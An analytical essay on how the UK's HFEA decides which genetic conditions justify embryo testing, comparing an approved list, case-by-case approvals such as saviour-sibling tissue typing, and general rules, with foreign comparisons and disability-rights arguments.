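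The same disease can be mild in one person and fatal in another, so one objection to a list is that it is too crude. Kaplow would reply that a law's level of detail is separate from whether officials settle its content in advance. The HFEA can divide a disease into types and approve only some of them. Jackson gave the example of Niemann-Pick disease. Children with type A usually die before they are three, while people with type B survive into adulthood and many lead full and normal lives, so the HFEA could approve only type A. Jackson also asked what the HFEA should do if doctors know that a disease varies but do not yet understand why. More detailed entries can't solve that problem, because nobody knows how to divide the disease into types.

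### Conditions that only one family has

The argument from cost depends on many families using the same entry. It is very strong for Huntington disease and cystic fibrosis, which many families have, but those conditions are already approved. The committee now spends its time on new entries. According to the March 2026 HFEA minutes, Flinter said these are increasingly rare, which weakens the argument. The average of seven or eight patients per application is weak evidence about these rarer diseases, because common conditions may account for most of the patients.

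For a disease that only one family has, the list saves officials no work. To give that family permission, the committee has to answer almost the same questions about inheritance, severity and penetrance as it would to approve the disease for everyone. A and R are then roughly equal, so approving the category takes about as much work as deciding the single case. The table's figures of 30 hours and 10 hours are unrealistic for a disease that is new to the committee.

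A general approval may still be worthwhile because another family might need the same test. If it takes no more work than a decision for one family, even a small chance of a second family justifies it. If it takes somewhat more, perhaps because members have to think about patients unlike the current one, the chance needs to be higher. Suppose a general approval takes 15 hours and a family decision takes 10. The general approval then saves work only if more than 1.5 families use it on average, including the first, so an even chance of one further family would just offset the extra five hours. The further family may be related to the first, because when a disease runs through several generations, a cousin at another clinic may want the same test.

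Rarity also weakens the argument from privacy. A published entry for Huntington disease identifies nobody, but an entry for a disease with two known cases might identify a particular couple. The HFEA anticipated this in 2009. Jackson explained that a clinic could submit evidence that its patients were at heightened risk of being identified, and the HFEA's chair and chief executive could then keep the disease off the published list. However, a family elsewhere with the same disease would not find it on the list, and the public could not question the decision.

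The HFEA can make its categories wider, so that each one covers more families. In 2005, it allowed clinics with permission for one chromosome rearrangement to test for others without a new decision each time. Many translocations occur in only one family, so listing each one separately would have saved almost no decisions. The committee also approves conditions in groups, which has a similar effect. According to HFEA figures, the committee added about two conditions for every successful application in 2025, although families may never request tests for some of the extra conditions.

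Wider categories save work only if their members are similar enough for one judgement to cover them all. This was fairly easy to accept for the technical side of translocations, because laboratories use the same methods to find them. It is harder to be confident that the rare diseases in a group are equally serious when doctors have seen only a few patients with each. If only one family is known to have a disease and no approved condition closely resembles it, an approval limited to that family gives a couple in it the same access to testing as a general approval would. It also lets the committee wait for better evidence before deciding for everyone else, but a second family would have to apply and wait for its own decision.

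## The case for deciding family by family, and the case for a general rule

The HFEA rarely limits its approval of a test for a single-gene disease to one family, but it decides every case of tissue typing (matching an embryo to a sick brother or sister) and mitochondrial donation family by family. Under purposes 1(a) and 1(e), clinics apply the wording of the Act themselves.

### Three methods under one Act

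The table follows the approvals that the HFEA described in its papers for May 2026, with mitochondrial donation added.

| | General rule | Approved list | Approval for each patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used for | 1(a), capacity for live birth; 1(e), doubt about parentage | 1(b), inherited abnormalities; 1(c), conditions linked to sex | 1(d), tissue typing; mitochondrial donation |
| Who decides | The clinic | The committee judges the condition, and the clinic judges the couple's risk | The committee |
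| When | Before each test | Once, before any clinic tests for the condition | Before each patient's treatment |
| On what facts | Whether the abnormality may prevent a live birth, or whose eggs or sperm made the embryo | Inheritance, severity and penetrance | The sick child's illness, or the woman's risk of passing on mitochondrial disease |
| With what record | The clinic's own files, which inspectors can read | Committee minutes and an entry on the list | Committee minutes on that patient |

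The division between clinics and the HFEA mostly depends on whether a question is factual or moral. Clinics can determine whether an abnormality could prevent a live birth and who an embryo's genetic parents are, because these are matters of medical fact. The HFEA decides the moral question of how bad a disease must be before people may choose between embryos.

Tissue typing is harder to explain in this way. The Act makes testing under 1(b) depend on the HFEA's view of the abnormality, but the same paragraph sets no such condition for 1(d). For 1(d), it requires only that the existing child has a serious condition that the new child's tissue, other than a whole organ, could treat. The HFEA could perhaps have published a list of treatable diseases and left clinics to check the rest, but it has reviewed each patient's case since the first application.

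### Why one answer may not suit every family

Once a condition is on the list, the approval applies to every couple at particular risk. The case for individual decisions is that couples with the same disease in the family can face quite different prospects.

Penetrance can vary between families. Two women may both carry a BRCA2 variant, but in one family most carriers have had cancer by the age of 50, and in the other most have reached old age without it. Suppose penetrance is 80% in the first family and 30% in the second. Each embryo has a 50% chance of inheriting the variant, so the chance of an affected child is 40% for the first woman and 15% for the second, but both women can have their embryos tested under the list.

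Age of onset can vary too. In Huntington disease, symptoms tend to start earlier in people with more repeats of a short piece of DNA. Someone who falls ill at 65 has had decades of healthy life, during which doctors could look for a treatment.

Families also differ in what they have been through, and under the HFEA's code of practice, clinics should consider how the people seeking treatment perceive the level of risk. A single decision for everybody cannot take account of each family's experience and perception of risk.

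A simple inequality shows when these differences justify individual reviews. Let d be the share of families whose particular facts would change the regulator's answer, H the harm of giving one family the wrong answer, and R the cost of reviewing one family, including its wait. Leaving aside the cost of creating the list entry, individual reviews are worthwhile when:

d × H > R

If the facts of each case would change the answer for one family in 100, reviewing every family is worthwhile only if a wrong answer does more harm than the burden of 100 reviews. If they would change it for one in four, the harm only has to exceed the burden of four reviews. This share of families, d, is close to zero for a disease that kills every affected child in infancy. It is probably higher for BRCA2, and higher still for tissue typing, because you can't tell from the name of a disease whether a particular sick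 child has another possible donor.

For single-gene diseases, however, couples do much of the screening out of milder cases themselves. IVF is demanding and about two cycles in three fail, so a couple with only a mild form of the disease in the family has good reason not to start. An official review would help only if the committee judged the family's situation better than the family and its doctors did, which is doubtful because the experience of an illness is so personal. The argument for review is stronger in tissue typing, where parents are under great pressure to save one child and nobody else in the consultation represents the interests of the child they would conceive.

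### The Hashmis and the Whitakers

Zain Hashmi had beta thalassaemia so severe that he depended on regular transfusions and might have died without a bone marrow transplant. His parents, Raj and Shahana, were both carriers. They first conceived a child naturally in the hope of a match, but the baby, though healthy, did not match Zain (Sheldon and Wilkinson, 2004, *Selecting Saviour Siblings*). A worldwide search for a donor also failed. Their clinic then asked the HFEA for permission to test embryos for both the disease and tissue type.

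The HFEA agreed in December 2001. Its chair, Ruth Deech, said it expected such treatment "only in very rare circumstances and under strict controls". It would decide future cases one by one, guided by published criteria. The sick child's condition had to be severe or life-threatening, and the family had to have explored all other treatments and sources of tissue. The recipient could not be a parent, and doctors were to take only cord blood. The embryos themselves had to be at risk of the sick child's disease.

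Each of the Hashmis' embryos had about a three in 16 chance (19%) of being suitable. When both parents are carriers, three embryos in four are free of the disease, and a sibling has a one in four chance of matching. Accounts of the first attempt differ slightly. Sheldon and Wilkinson reported 14 embryos and no match, while *Reproductive Opportunities and Regulatory Challenges* reported 15 embryos and one match, which carried the thalassaemia gene. The couple made a second attempt in Chicago, where two of ten embryos seemed suitable, but no pregnancy followed.

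Michelle and Jayson Whitaker asked for embryos to be tissue typed to find a match for their son Charlie, who had Diamond Blackfan anaemia, in which the bone marrow makes few or no red blood cells. He needed daylong transfusions and daily injections. A transplant from a matching sibling offered a 90% chance of recovery, but doctors had to do it within about 18 months. Charlie's form of the disease was not inherited, so the Whitakers' next child had the same chance of having it as any other child, between five and seven in a million. The HFEA refused permission because the couple's embryos were not at risk.

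The HFEA reasoned that testing served the interests of the Hashmis' next child as well as Zain's, whereas only Charlie would benefit directly in the Whitakers' case. It also reasoned that the new child might suffer later from knowing why the parents had chosen that embryo. The first part of this reasoning is weak, because testing leads the clinic to transfer a different embryo rather than curing an affected one. Without testing, a child born to the Hashmis after it would not have had thalassaemia, but most likely would not have been born.

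A better defence of the distinction is that taking cells from an embryo might harm it. The Hashmis' embryos needed a biopsy anyway, to test for thalassaemia, but the Whitakers' embryos would have had one only for Charlie's sake. The HFEA's own ethics committee had considered families in the Whitakers' position and recommended allowing tissue typing for them too.

The Whitakers went to a clinic in Chicago, and their son Jamie, a perfect match for Charlie, was born in June 2003. The press reported that eight more couples planned to avoid the HFEA in the same way. The HFEA later changed its policy. According to BioEdge, a bioethics news site, some IVF doctors had lobbied hard before the change. The British Medical Association welcomed the new policy, but Josephine Quintavalle of the campaign group Comment on Reproductive Ethics (CORE) complained that the HFEA had decided "behind closed doors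 without any consultation with the public".

These two cases support individual decisions less strongly than they first appear to. Only a review of the family, by the clinic or the committee, could establish that the Hashmis had searched for a donor and failed. But the HFEA refused the Whitakers because their son Charlie's disease was not inherited, and a one-line rule would have given every family in that position the same answer. Although the HFEA looked at each case separately, it still let a general criterion outweigh the severity of Charlie's illness, the urgency and the lack of a cure.

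### The *Quintavalle* ruling

CORE challenged the Hashmi decision in court under the Act as it stood before the 2008 reform. That version did not set out the five purposes of embryo testing. It allowed the HFEA to license services that helped women to carry children, including practices to determine whether embryos were "suitable" for transfer.

The HFEA first argued that tissue typing needed no licence, because the laboratory tested a cell that an embryologist had already removed. The courts rejected this argument. In the Court of Appeal, Lord Justice Mance reasoned that the HFEA could not license a biopsy if one of the biopsy's two basic purposes fell outside the Act. Sheldon and Wilkinson pointed out that if the courts had accepted the HFEA's argument, couples at risk of a genetic disease could have had a range of tests that the law denied to everyone else, including tests for sex selection.

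The two sides mainly disagreed about what "suitable" meant. CORE said an embryo was suitable if it could become a healthy child, and warned that a broader meaning would let parents choose hair and eye colour. The HFEA said Mrs Hashmi could regard an embryo as unsuitable unless it was both healthy and a match for Zain. In *R (Quintavalle) v Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority* (2002), Mr Justice Maurice Kay sided with CORE in the High Court because tissue typing made no difference to whether a woman could carry the pregnancy.

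The Court of Appeal reversed his decision in 2003. It accepted that testing for a genetic disease helps a woman to carry a child, since some carriers would be unwilling to have children without it. Tissue typing helped Mrs Hashmi in the same way, because her wish for another child depended on that child being able to save Zain.

The House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, agreed in *Quintavalle v Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority* (2005). According to the BMJ's *Law lords give the go ahead for creation of “saviour siblings”*, all five judges held that the HFEA could license disease testing and tissue typing, together or separately, which covered families like the Whitakers as well as the Hashmis. By then the Hashmis had tried IVF six times without success.

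*What the House of Lords Hashmi ruling really means*, a commentary in the Progress Educational Trust's newsletter BioNews, said the judges had treated the case as a narrow question about the HFEA's powers. They did not decide whether creating a "saviour sibling" was right. On the commentary's reading, they thought Parliament had set up a regulator so that it could make informed and fairly quick decisions as technology developed. The ruling therefore protects the HFEA's discretion without favouring individual approvals over a list.

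A law journal article, also called *Quintavalle*, argued that the judges had misinterpreted strict provisions of the Act and brought social selection of embryos into the law. It also criticised them for ignoring the embryos that fail to match. Parliament removed the legal doubt in 2008 by making tissue typing a permitted purpose, and the wording does not require the embryo itself to be at risk.

### Five approvals out of five

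For mitochondrial donation, by contrast, Parliament approved two techniques in 2015, and the committee decides whether each patient qualifies. There is a good medical reason to consider patients separately, because the proportion of faulty mitochondria varies between women in the same family, and even between one woman's eggs. The name of the disease is therefore a poor guide to a particular patient's risk.

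The committee considered five cases in 2025 and approved all of them. This shows that it was satisfied with every application it received, and that the need for its permission did not in the end stop any of those five patients. It says very little about how strict the committee is. Suppose it would refuse one application in five over the long run. It would still approve five in a row about a third of the time:

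0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.33

Even a committee that refused 45% of applications would approve five in a row about one time in 20. The figures also don't show that the committee is more lenient with individual patients than with diseases, because at the 96% approval rate for PGT-M, five approvals in a row would be by far the most likely result.

Doctors also choose which patients to put forward, just as clinics choose which diseases to apply for. Better evidence would come from the patients doctors decided not to put forward, the applications the committee sent back with questions, and a second panel's verdict on the same papers.

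One BioNews comment on reforming the Act doubted that the committee was the right body for the job. It argued that the committee lacked the expertise, by the HFEA's own admission, and was not notably transparent, and that a specialist research ethics authority might earn as much public trust. It also questioned why both Houses should have to approve each new technique once Parliament has accepted the purpose of preventing serious mitochondrial disease. The comment would have Parliament decide the purpose and a small expert body approve the techniques. This division seems sensible, although a technique that alters what a child inherits can raise moral questions of its own.

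### Leaving the choice to parents and clinics

Under a general rule, Parliament would say what embryo testing is for, and couples and their doctors would decide whether a test qualified. The BioNews commentary on the Hashmi case noted the advantage that families would no longer have to "parade the private tragedy of a family through committees, courts and the media".

The philosopher Julian Savulescu, who defends reproductive choice, argued in 2001 for "procreative beneficence", the principle that couples should select, from the children they could have, the one they expect to have the best life. He thought doctors could put this moral reason to couples, but that the state should not enforce it, so couples would remain free to choose differently. Emily Jackson defends reproductive choice on grounds of equality. The state does not examine people who conceive without medical help before they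 have children, and she sees no good reason to treat people differently because they need a clinic.

In Great Britain, the Abortion Act 1967 allows an abortion at any stage of pregnancy if two doctors believe in good faith that there is a substantial risk of serious handicap. It has no list of conditions, and no committee decides what "serious" means. Two doctors can therefore decide that a condition is serious enough to end a pregnancy at 30 weeks, but they cannot decide that it is serious enough to test for in an embryo of 150 cells. The BioNews commentary described a similar inconsistency in the Hashmi case. If CORE had won, it would have been illegal to select an embryo for its tissue type, but legal for Mrs Hashmi to conceive repeatedly and end each pregnancy in which the tissue type did not match.

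The committee's high approval rate for PGT-M also supports the case for a general rule, since it suggests that most families wait for an answer their clinic could have predicted.

The comparison with abortion is not exact. Pregnancy takes place in a woman's body, which gives her a claim to decide that nobody has over embryos in a laboratory. A couple with eight embryos is also choosing between possible children, rather than deciding whether to continue one pregnancy. These differences justify some regulation of embryo testing, but it is less clear that they justify a central decision on every disease.

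HFEA staff replied in May 2026 that the assessment of seriousness is "reserved to the HFEA", and the Act's wording on purpose 1(b) supports them. A clinic that relied on its own judgement would therefore be acting unlawfully, even if geneticists agreed with it. This legal argument establishes what clinics may do now, but it is not a reason for Parliament to keep the law as it is.

There are better reasons to keep it. Different clinics would draw the line in different places, so a couple's access would again depend on where they went. Private clinics also earn money from testing, which gives them a motive to interpret "serious" generously. And some disabled people argue that the choice is not purely private, because decisions about which diseases justify testing affect them too.

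Much of the disagreement comes from confusing what the standard should be with who should apply it. Savulescu's principle would drop the "serious" standard and let parents use any information relevant to how well a child's life is likely to go. Someone could reject that principle and still think doctors can apply the present test. Letting doctors apply it would be a much smaller reform, and the HFEA already trusts clinics to that extent under purpose 1(a).

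### Records for tests that clinics approve themselves

Clinics' use of purpose 1(a) suggests some of the difficulties. While preparing new guidance, HFEA staff found that people in the sector had a "varied understanding" of what the Act permits. Staff thought this was partly because people talked about types of test, such as PGT-A (a test for the wrong number of chromosomes), instead of the purposes in the Act. The draft guidance avoids long lists of allowed and forbidden tests. Clinics are instead expected to ask whether each test serves a permitted purpose, which staff thought would help the guidance stay current as technology changes.

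The limits of 1(a) can be unclear. It covers a missing or extra whole chromosome. But a microdeletion, in which a small piece of a chromosome is missing, may cause a disability without affecting survival. A clinic that tested for one under 1(a) anyway would be selecting against a disability without the HFEA having considered whether that disability was serious.

The record-keeping rules that the HFEA agreed in May 2026 focus on these uncertain cases. A clinic does not have to explain a 1(a) test for whole chromosomes. If it wants to look for anything else, such as a rearrangement, a microdeletion or a microduplication, it must write down the reason, the supporting evidence and the date of the request before it asks for the test. Clinics must also record the reason for every test under 1(e). Clinics can put the details on an ordinary treatment booking form, which they keep and inspectors may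 ask to see.

This improves a general rule and takes little effort. It makes staff think about the legal purpose before testing, and it gives inspectors something to check. But it can't prevent mistakes as prior approval can. Inspectors may come only once every two years, and by then a clinic that has misread 1(a) may have chosen between many couples' embryos on the wrong basis. Clinics also don't send the forms to the HFEA, so the regulator will find it hard to notice when two clinics interpret the rule differently.

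### Singapore, France and Germany

Singapore has a list like the UK's, but the government keeps it. Embryo testing began there as a pilot programme in 2005 (Ministry of Health, *Introduction of Pre-Implantation Genetic Testing for Monogenic / Single Gene Defects*, 2021) and became a regulated service in 2021. The ministry's *Approved Providers of Pre-Implantation Genetic Testing for Monogenic / Single Gene Defects* (2024, updated September 2026) lists 11 approved fertility centres and one laboratory. They may test for conditions on the government's list, but need the ministry's approval to test for any others.

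The list forms part of each provider's licence conditions, so Singapore's Ministry of Health adds diseases by changing the licences. It gave notice of one set of additions on 11 February 2025 and ordered them on 14 March, according to its *Written Direction on Modifications to Licence Conditions* (2025). The list also restricts laboratory methods. For example, a laboratory that uses sequencing to test for chromosome rearrangements may read the DNA only at low coverage, which limits what else it can discover. The HFEA's list names diseases, and separate rules cover laboratory methods.

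France has doctors apply a general standard to each couple and keeps no national list of diseases. Under its Public Health Code, a doctor at a multidisciplinary centre for prenatal diagnosis must certify that the couple is highly likely to have a child with a particularly serious genetic disease, incurable at the time of diagnosis. French law uses almost the same words for late abortions on medical grounds, and the same kind of centre assesses those cases, so France largely avoids the mismatch in British law between the rules for embryos and those for fetuses. French doctors also judge each disease by the treatments available when the couple comes forward.

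Germany decides couple by couple. Its Embryo Protection Act generally bans embryo testing, with exceptions for a high risk of a serious hereditary disease and for serious damage likely to cause a stillbirth or miscarriage. An ethics commission must approve each application. German legislators chose not to make a list of diseases, partly because it might look like an official judgment on the people who have them.

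Germany decides family by family, but general questions still arose there. When the Bavarian commission refused a couple at risk of passing on myotonic dystrophy, a muscle-wasting disease, the woman sued. The Federal Administrative Court ruled in her favour in 2020 and held that courts could fully review a commission's judgement of whether a disease was serious enough. Other couples with the same disease can now cite the ruling, much as British families can point to an entry on the list.

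The German commissions also differ from the HFEA's committee in their membership. Each has eight members: four doctors, an ethicist, a lawyer, a representative of patients and a representative of disabled people's organisations. An application needs the support of two-thirds of its commission's members. The UK guarantees a lay majority on the HFEA itself, but the Act reserves no place for a disabled person or someone from an affected family.

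## Who judges whether a condition is serious

The HFEA's Statutory Approvals Committee decides which genetic conditions are serious enough for embryo testing. Parliament guaranteed a lay majority on the HFEA's board, which delegates these decisions to the committee, but the committee's rules set no minimum number of lay members.

### Lay members on the board and the committee

Twelve of the 14 board members attended the meeting of 20 May 2026, and the HFEA counted eight of them as lay and four as professional. Six months earlier the split was seven lay to five professional, according to the HFEA's *Minutes of the Authority meeting on 19 November 2025* (2025). The biographies on the HFEA's *Meet our Authority members* page do not use these labels, but both counts fit if the professionals are three doctors, an embryologist and a nurse who managed a fertility clinic, and the other nine members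 are lay.

These nine all count as lay under the HFEA's narrow definition, but they are not a cross-section of the public. They include a retired bishop, a former BBC film-maker and an adviser on health data, but also an emeritus professor of cancer biology and a former deputy chief scientist of Genomics England. Rosamund Scott, a professor of medical law, has written a book on prenatal and embryo testing. Anya Sizer oversaw patient care at a fertility clinic for seven years and has two children from IVF.

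The health secretary appoints these members rather than drawing them by lot. Scott, Sizer and two others began three-year terms in October 2024, according to the HFEA's *New members appointed to the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority*. The HFEA's chair then chooses which members sit on the committee. People on these bodies are "all chosen for their expertise in particular areas", according to the HFEA's *Our Authority, committees and panels* page. Appointment can find people willing to read long medical papers regularly for three years, but it misses nearly everyone who would never think of applying.

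Under the HFEA's standing orders of June 2026, the committee has a pool of up to ten board members, and no more than five attend each meeting. Three members can make a decision if one of them is the chair or a deputy. Members may not abstain. A simple majority decides, and the chair has a casting vote in a tie.

At a full board meeting, the HFEA's chair can stop a vote if most of the members needed for a quorum are professionals. The committee's rules have no such safeguard, so three professionals could validly add a condition to the list with no lay member present. By contrast, the law requires that most members of the separate committee that hears clinics' objections to licensing decisions have no professional interest.

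In practice the committee is usually mixed, but its chair and one of its deputy chairs are now doctors. The chair is Frances Flinter, a clinical geneticist who spent 25 years on an embryo-testing team. Her deputies are Geeta Nargund, a fertility doctor, and Alex Kafetz, the adviser on health data, according to the HFEA's *Annual report and accounts 2025 to 2026*. David Archard, a philosopher, chaired the committee in January 2016, and Jonathan Herring, a law professor, chaired it in 2023. The Warnock committee wanted a lay person to chair the new authority. The Act requires a lay chair for the authority's board, but not for the committee that makes these decisions.

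A geneticist who chairs the committee can question a clinic's evidence more sharply than most lay people could. But the chair also leads the discussion and can break a tie, so a medical chair gives medical professionals more influence than their numbers suggest.

### Where specialists shape the decision

The clinic, the peer reviewer and the specialist adviser supply most of what members know about a condition when they discuss it. Alan Fryer was the specialist adviser for MRXS33 in 2023 and the NR5A1 conditions in 2024.

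Specialists also influence which conditions the committee considers. When an application arrives, HFEA staff check whether the committee could approve similar conditions at the same time. The committee approved 31 conditions alongside MRXS33 from a list that the peer reviewer had drawn up, though members could have refused any of them.

These advisers have no vote, but they can still influence decisions because a lay member who doubts a medical claim usually has no other evidence to weigh against it. Members can question the adviser or postpone the decision. In July 2025, HFEA board members heard that the committee sometimes adjourns to gather more information.

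Whether a condition is serious is partly a medical question and partly a moral one. Doctors can say how many patients have seizures and how often surgery works, but they have no special authority on whether a life with those problems is bad enough to justify choosing a different embryo. Lay members' views should count most on that moral question.

Whether a condition is serious is a moral question, but the medical description can decide the answer before anyone considers it. Doctors see patients when they are ill, and the first published cases of a rare disease tend to be severe, because mildly affected people may never have a genetic test. A lay member who reads only those cases will naturally conclude that the disease is serious.

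The statement from Genetic Alliance UK is the main corrective. In November 2025, several committee members told the HFEA board that the statement was important for hearing the patient's voice. But one charity has to describe the lives of people who may disagree with each other, and for a very rare disease it may have few families to ask. The HFEA also writes a definition of each condition in plain language, as Herring told the board in November 2023, but only after the committee has approved the condition.

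One way to measure the specialists' influence would be to count how often the committee rejects their advice. It followed the advice in both the MRXS33 and NR5A1 decisions, but two cases are too few to show much, and even a complete count would be hard to interpret. If members followed the adviser 95 times out of 100, they might be deferring to him, or they might have reached the same view after reading the same papers. Cases in which the specialist was unsure would be more informative. One example is the two milder conditions in the MRXS33 group, where Fryer's opinion that the learning disability was significant was enough for the committee.

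The public cannot see whether lay and professional members vote differently, because under the HFEA's standing orders minutes do not usually record individual votes or who made which comment. This lets members speak freely, but it also means the minutes would not normally show that a lay member had argued against an approval and lost.

### The NR5A1 decision

The committee's decision on the gene NR5A1 shows how much can depend on the meaning of "serious". The gene helps to control the development of the sex organs and of the adrenal glands, which make several essential hormones. On 29 October 2024, four members considered a London clinic's request to test for three conditions that changes in this gene can cause. Nargund chaired the meeting, and the other members were Tim Child, also a fertility doctor, and two lay members, Kafetz and the retired bishop Graham James. If the two doctors had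 disagreed with the two lay members, Nargund's casting vote would have decided the outcome.

Two of the conditions affect sex development. The medical catalogue lists them as "sex reversal", though many people prefer "intersex variations" or "differences of sex development". In 46,XY sex reversal 3, a child has the X and Y chromosomes typical of boys, but most often has genitals that are not clearly male or female. Some children look like typical girls, and others have male genitals with the urethra opening in an unusual place. In 46,XX sex reversal 4, a child with two X chromosomes has partly masculine genitals and may have testes. The third condition is adrenal insufficiency, in which the body makes too little of certain hormones.

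According to the HFEA's minutes, a parent with a relevant variant has a 50% chance of passing it on. A high proportion of people with the variant develop the condition, though probably not all, and the effects vary greatly. Some patients inherit the variant from a fertile parent who has mild symptoms or none.

The gene is associated with five conditions in the catalogue, including an early loss of ovarian function and a failure to produce sperm. The peer reviewer thought the clinic was asking for only the other three, and the committee agreed to consider only those. Here a specialist narrowed the application, whereas the reviewer of MRXS33 had widened that one. The distinction between the five conditions may matter less when embryos are tested than it does on the list of approved conditions. Embryologists can look for the altered gene, but its effects vary so much that finding it may not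 tell them which of the five a child would have.

The members had the minutes of three earlier decisions on related conditions, from 2005, 2016 and 2019, and 16 comments emailed by the public. The minutes of this meeting describe the comments as "a further perspective on the impact of the condition on patients and their families", but do not record what the writers argued, whether they supported the application, or how the committee answered them. They also record no disagreement among the members.

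The committee approved all three conditions. For the two that affect sex development, it reasoned that in the worst case a child could need many complex and painful operations, which might not succeed. The child would also be at risk of a life-threatening adrenal crisis and might need hormones for life. Members also considered the psychological difficulties that could last into adulthood, including those of knowing that one's fertility is impaired. The committee approved the third condition, adrenal insufficiency, because of the risk of a crisis and the need for lifelong treatment.

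Intersex campaigners could challenge the reasoning about surgery. They have long opposed medically unnecessary early operations meant to make a child's genitals look typical, and would say that much of this harm comes from what doctors and parents do and could be avoided by not operating. The minutes present the operations as something the condition requires. They do mention "difficult decisions" about the sex in which to raise a child, and that some patients later have their gender reassigned.

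This objection does not apply to adrenal failure, which can kill whatever anybody thinks about sex and gender. But the minutes call it rare in people with NR5A1 variants, and that exposes a problem with judging conditions by their worst symptoms. If only some forms of a disease are serious, the risk that the Act tells the committee to assess is lower than the penetrance:

chance of a serious form = penetrance × share of affected people whose form is serious

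Suppose that 90% of people with a variant have some symptoms, but only one in ten of those people has a dangerous form. The chance of the dangerous form is then 0.9 × 0.1, or 9%. A committee that combined the penetrance for any symptoms with the severity of the worst cases would mistakenly put that chance at 90%. A 9% risk might well be significant, but members should know that this is the figure they are judging.

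The committee may not have made this mistake. Unclear genitals are the most common result of 46,XY sex reversal 3, so if the members thought them serious in themselves, the high penetrance was the right figure to use. But the minutes list the common and rare effects together and do not record which would have been enough on their own. An intersex person who objected to the decision could not tell whether the committee had judged intersex bodies to be a serious medical problem or had mainly feared adrenal failure.

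### What "serious" means

One view is that seriousness is a property of the disease, so a committee can measure it by early death, pain, loss of abilities and the burden of treatment, and give every family the same answer. This view suits a list of approved conditions. It also stops parents from presenting a prejudice or a minor worry as a medical reason.

The opposing view is that seriousness depends on the life a person would lead and on the family around them. A condition that needs daily care may be manageable for parents with money and helpful relatives, but overwhelming for a couple who already have two affected children. On this view, doctors can describe a disease in detail and still not know how serious it would be for a particular family.

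Experts disagree among themselves too. In a survey that Dorothy Wertz and Bartha Knoppers published in 2002, genetics professionals named conditions that they considered lethal, serious but not lethal, or not serious. Some professionals called a condition serious while others put the same condition in a different category. Adding more specialists to the committee will not settle whether a condition is serious if specialists cannot agree on how to classify it.

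Rosamund Scott has written on this question for two decades, most fully in *Choosing Between Possible Lives* (2007), where she examined why the law should require a serious reason for choosing between embryos at all. Protecting the future child justifies this requirement for very few diseases, because testing leads to the birth of a different child, as in the Hashmis' case. Avoiding the birth is better for the affected child only if its life would be so full of suffering that it was not worth living.

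Most conditions on the list are much less severe than that. People with a BRCA2 variant, for example, usually have decades of good health. The case for testing must therefore rest largely on the interests of the parents, who would have to care for an ill child or watch a daughter develop the cancer that killed her grandmother. If their interests justify the test, it is odd for a committee to judge seriousness without hearing from any particular parents.

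A defender of the list could fairly reply that the committee decides only that a couple could reasonably want to avoid a condition, not that every couple should, and leaves each couple to choose. The worst-case approach makes more sense on this reading, because parents may reasonably fear the worst form of a disease even if most patients have a milder one. But this is a lower standard than the Act's words suggest, and if it is the real standard, the committee should say so openly.

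The committee's minutes combine both views. They describe the disease in medical terms and record that members considered its emotional, psychological and physical effects on patients and their families. Because the approval is for everyone, members have to imagine the family. In the NR5A1 case, patients or relatives may have been among the 16 people who wrote in, so it is a pity that the minutes leave out what they wrote.

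In May 2026 the HFEA board asked Scott, Flinter and Child to sign off its new guidance on embryo testing. Scott is one lay member among nine, but she has more expertise than the doctors on the meaning of "serious".

### The disability-rights objection

Some disabled people object to any attempt to decide which conditions justify choosing another embryo. Adrienne Asch, a blind American bioethicist, made the best-known version of this argument, partly in work with Erik Parens in the late 1990s. Asch supported a woman's right to abortion, but she distinguished between a woman who does not want any child at that time and one who wants a child but rejects this one because of a single trait. In the second case, she argued, the parents let one fact about the future child stand for everything else it might become. She thought this expressed a hurtful view of people with the same trait.

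Asch wrote mainly about prenatal testing and abortion. Couples choosing between embryos do not end a pregnancy, but they still reject some possible children because of one trait, so her argument also applies to them.

It rests partly on the factual claim that people without disabilities overestimate how bad disability is. There is some evidence for this. Gary Albrecht and Patrick Devlieger interviewed 153 disabled people for a study published in 1999, and over half of those with serious disabilities described their quality of life as good or excellent. A committee of mostly healthy people should therefore be wary of its first reaction to a list of symptoms. But the study could include only people who were able to give an interview, so it provides little evidence about boys with the most severe forms of MRXS33, who may never speak, or about children who die in infancy.

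The philosopher Allen Buchanan replied that people can want to avoid a disability without thinking less of anyone who has it. A pregnant woman who takes folic acid to prevent spina bifida does not insult people with spina bifida. Another philosopher, James Lindemann Nelson, doubted that a private choice sends any clear message. A couple might choose an unaffected embryo because they are poor, exhausted or grieving for another child, and an onlooker could not tell why.

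Nelson's reply is much more convincing about couples than about the HFEA. An official body publishes the list and gives its reasons in the minutes, so it is much easier to read a message into the list than into a couple's choice. Besides permitting testing, the Act forbids clinics to prefer an embryo they know has a serious abnormality. Deaf campaigners protested against this rule when Parliament was considering it, because it would stop deaf parents from choosing a deaf child. It is hard to tell them that the law merely respects parents' choices when it lets parents choose a hearing child but not a deaf one.

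The British sociologist Tom Shakespeare, who has a form of restricted growth, took a position between the two sides. In *Disability Rights and Wrongs* (2006), he rejected the claim that prenatal testing is simply discrimination against disabled people, and accepted that parents can have good reasons to avoid some impairments. He was more worried about the circumstances in which parents choose, because they may hear about a disability only from doctors and may fear that they will get no help in raising a disabled child. On this view, parents should have better information and support, and remain free to choose.

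The HFEA could act on much of this without abolishing the list. It could reserve committee places for disabled people, as German ethics commissions do, and summarise the public comments it receives. The committee could also identify the symptom that makes a condition serious. An entry based on adrenal failure would be much less likely to offend intersex people than one that seemed to be based on the shape of a child's genitals. Parliament could lift the ban on preferring an affected embryo, though it would then have to decide whether parents may choose a child with a serious illness.

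Several board members have some knowledge of disability. The chair, Julia Chain, was deputy chair of a learning disability charity for over eight years, and the deputy chair, Catharine Seddon, is a trustee of a special needs charity. This experience is useful, but it is different from having the disability that the committee is discussing.

### What a citizens' jury decided

In September 2022, a citizens' jury of 21 people met for four days near Cambridge to discuss genome editing, in which scientists would change an embryo's DNA to remove a disease instead of choosing another embryo. UK law forbids starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo. According to Wellcome Connecting Science's *Report of the UK Citizens Jury on Human Embryo Editing* (2022), the jurors were asked whether there were "any circumstances" in which a government should consider changing the law to allow editing for serious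 genetic conditions. Seventeen said yes and four said no.

The organisers chose jurors by lottery from people with experience of genetic conditions, not from the general public. Genetic Alliance UK advertised for applicants, and 95 eligible people applied. The organisers drew names in rounds, picking 12 people who had considered embryo testing, 11 of them women, then five men, then seven people from ethnic minorities. They wanted the jury to resemble patients who use NHS genetics services, so they aimed for three women to every man and favoured people under 44. They also aimed for half the jurors to be from ethnic minorities, whom genetics research often misses.

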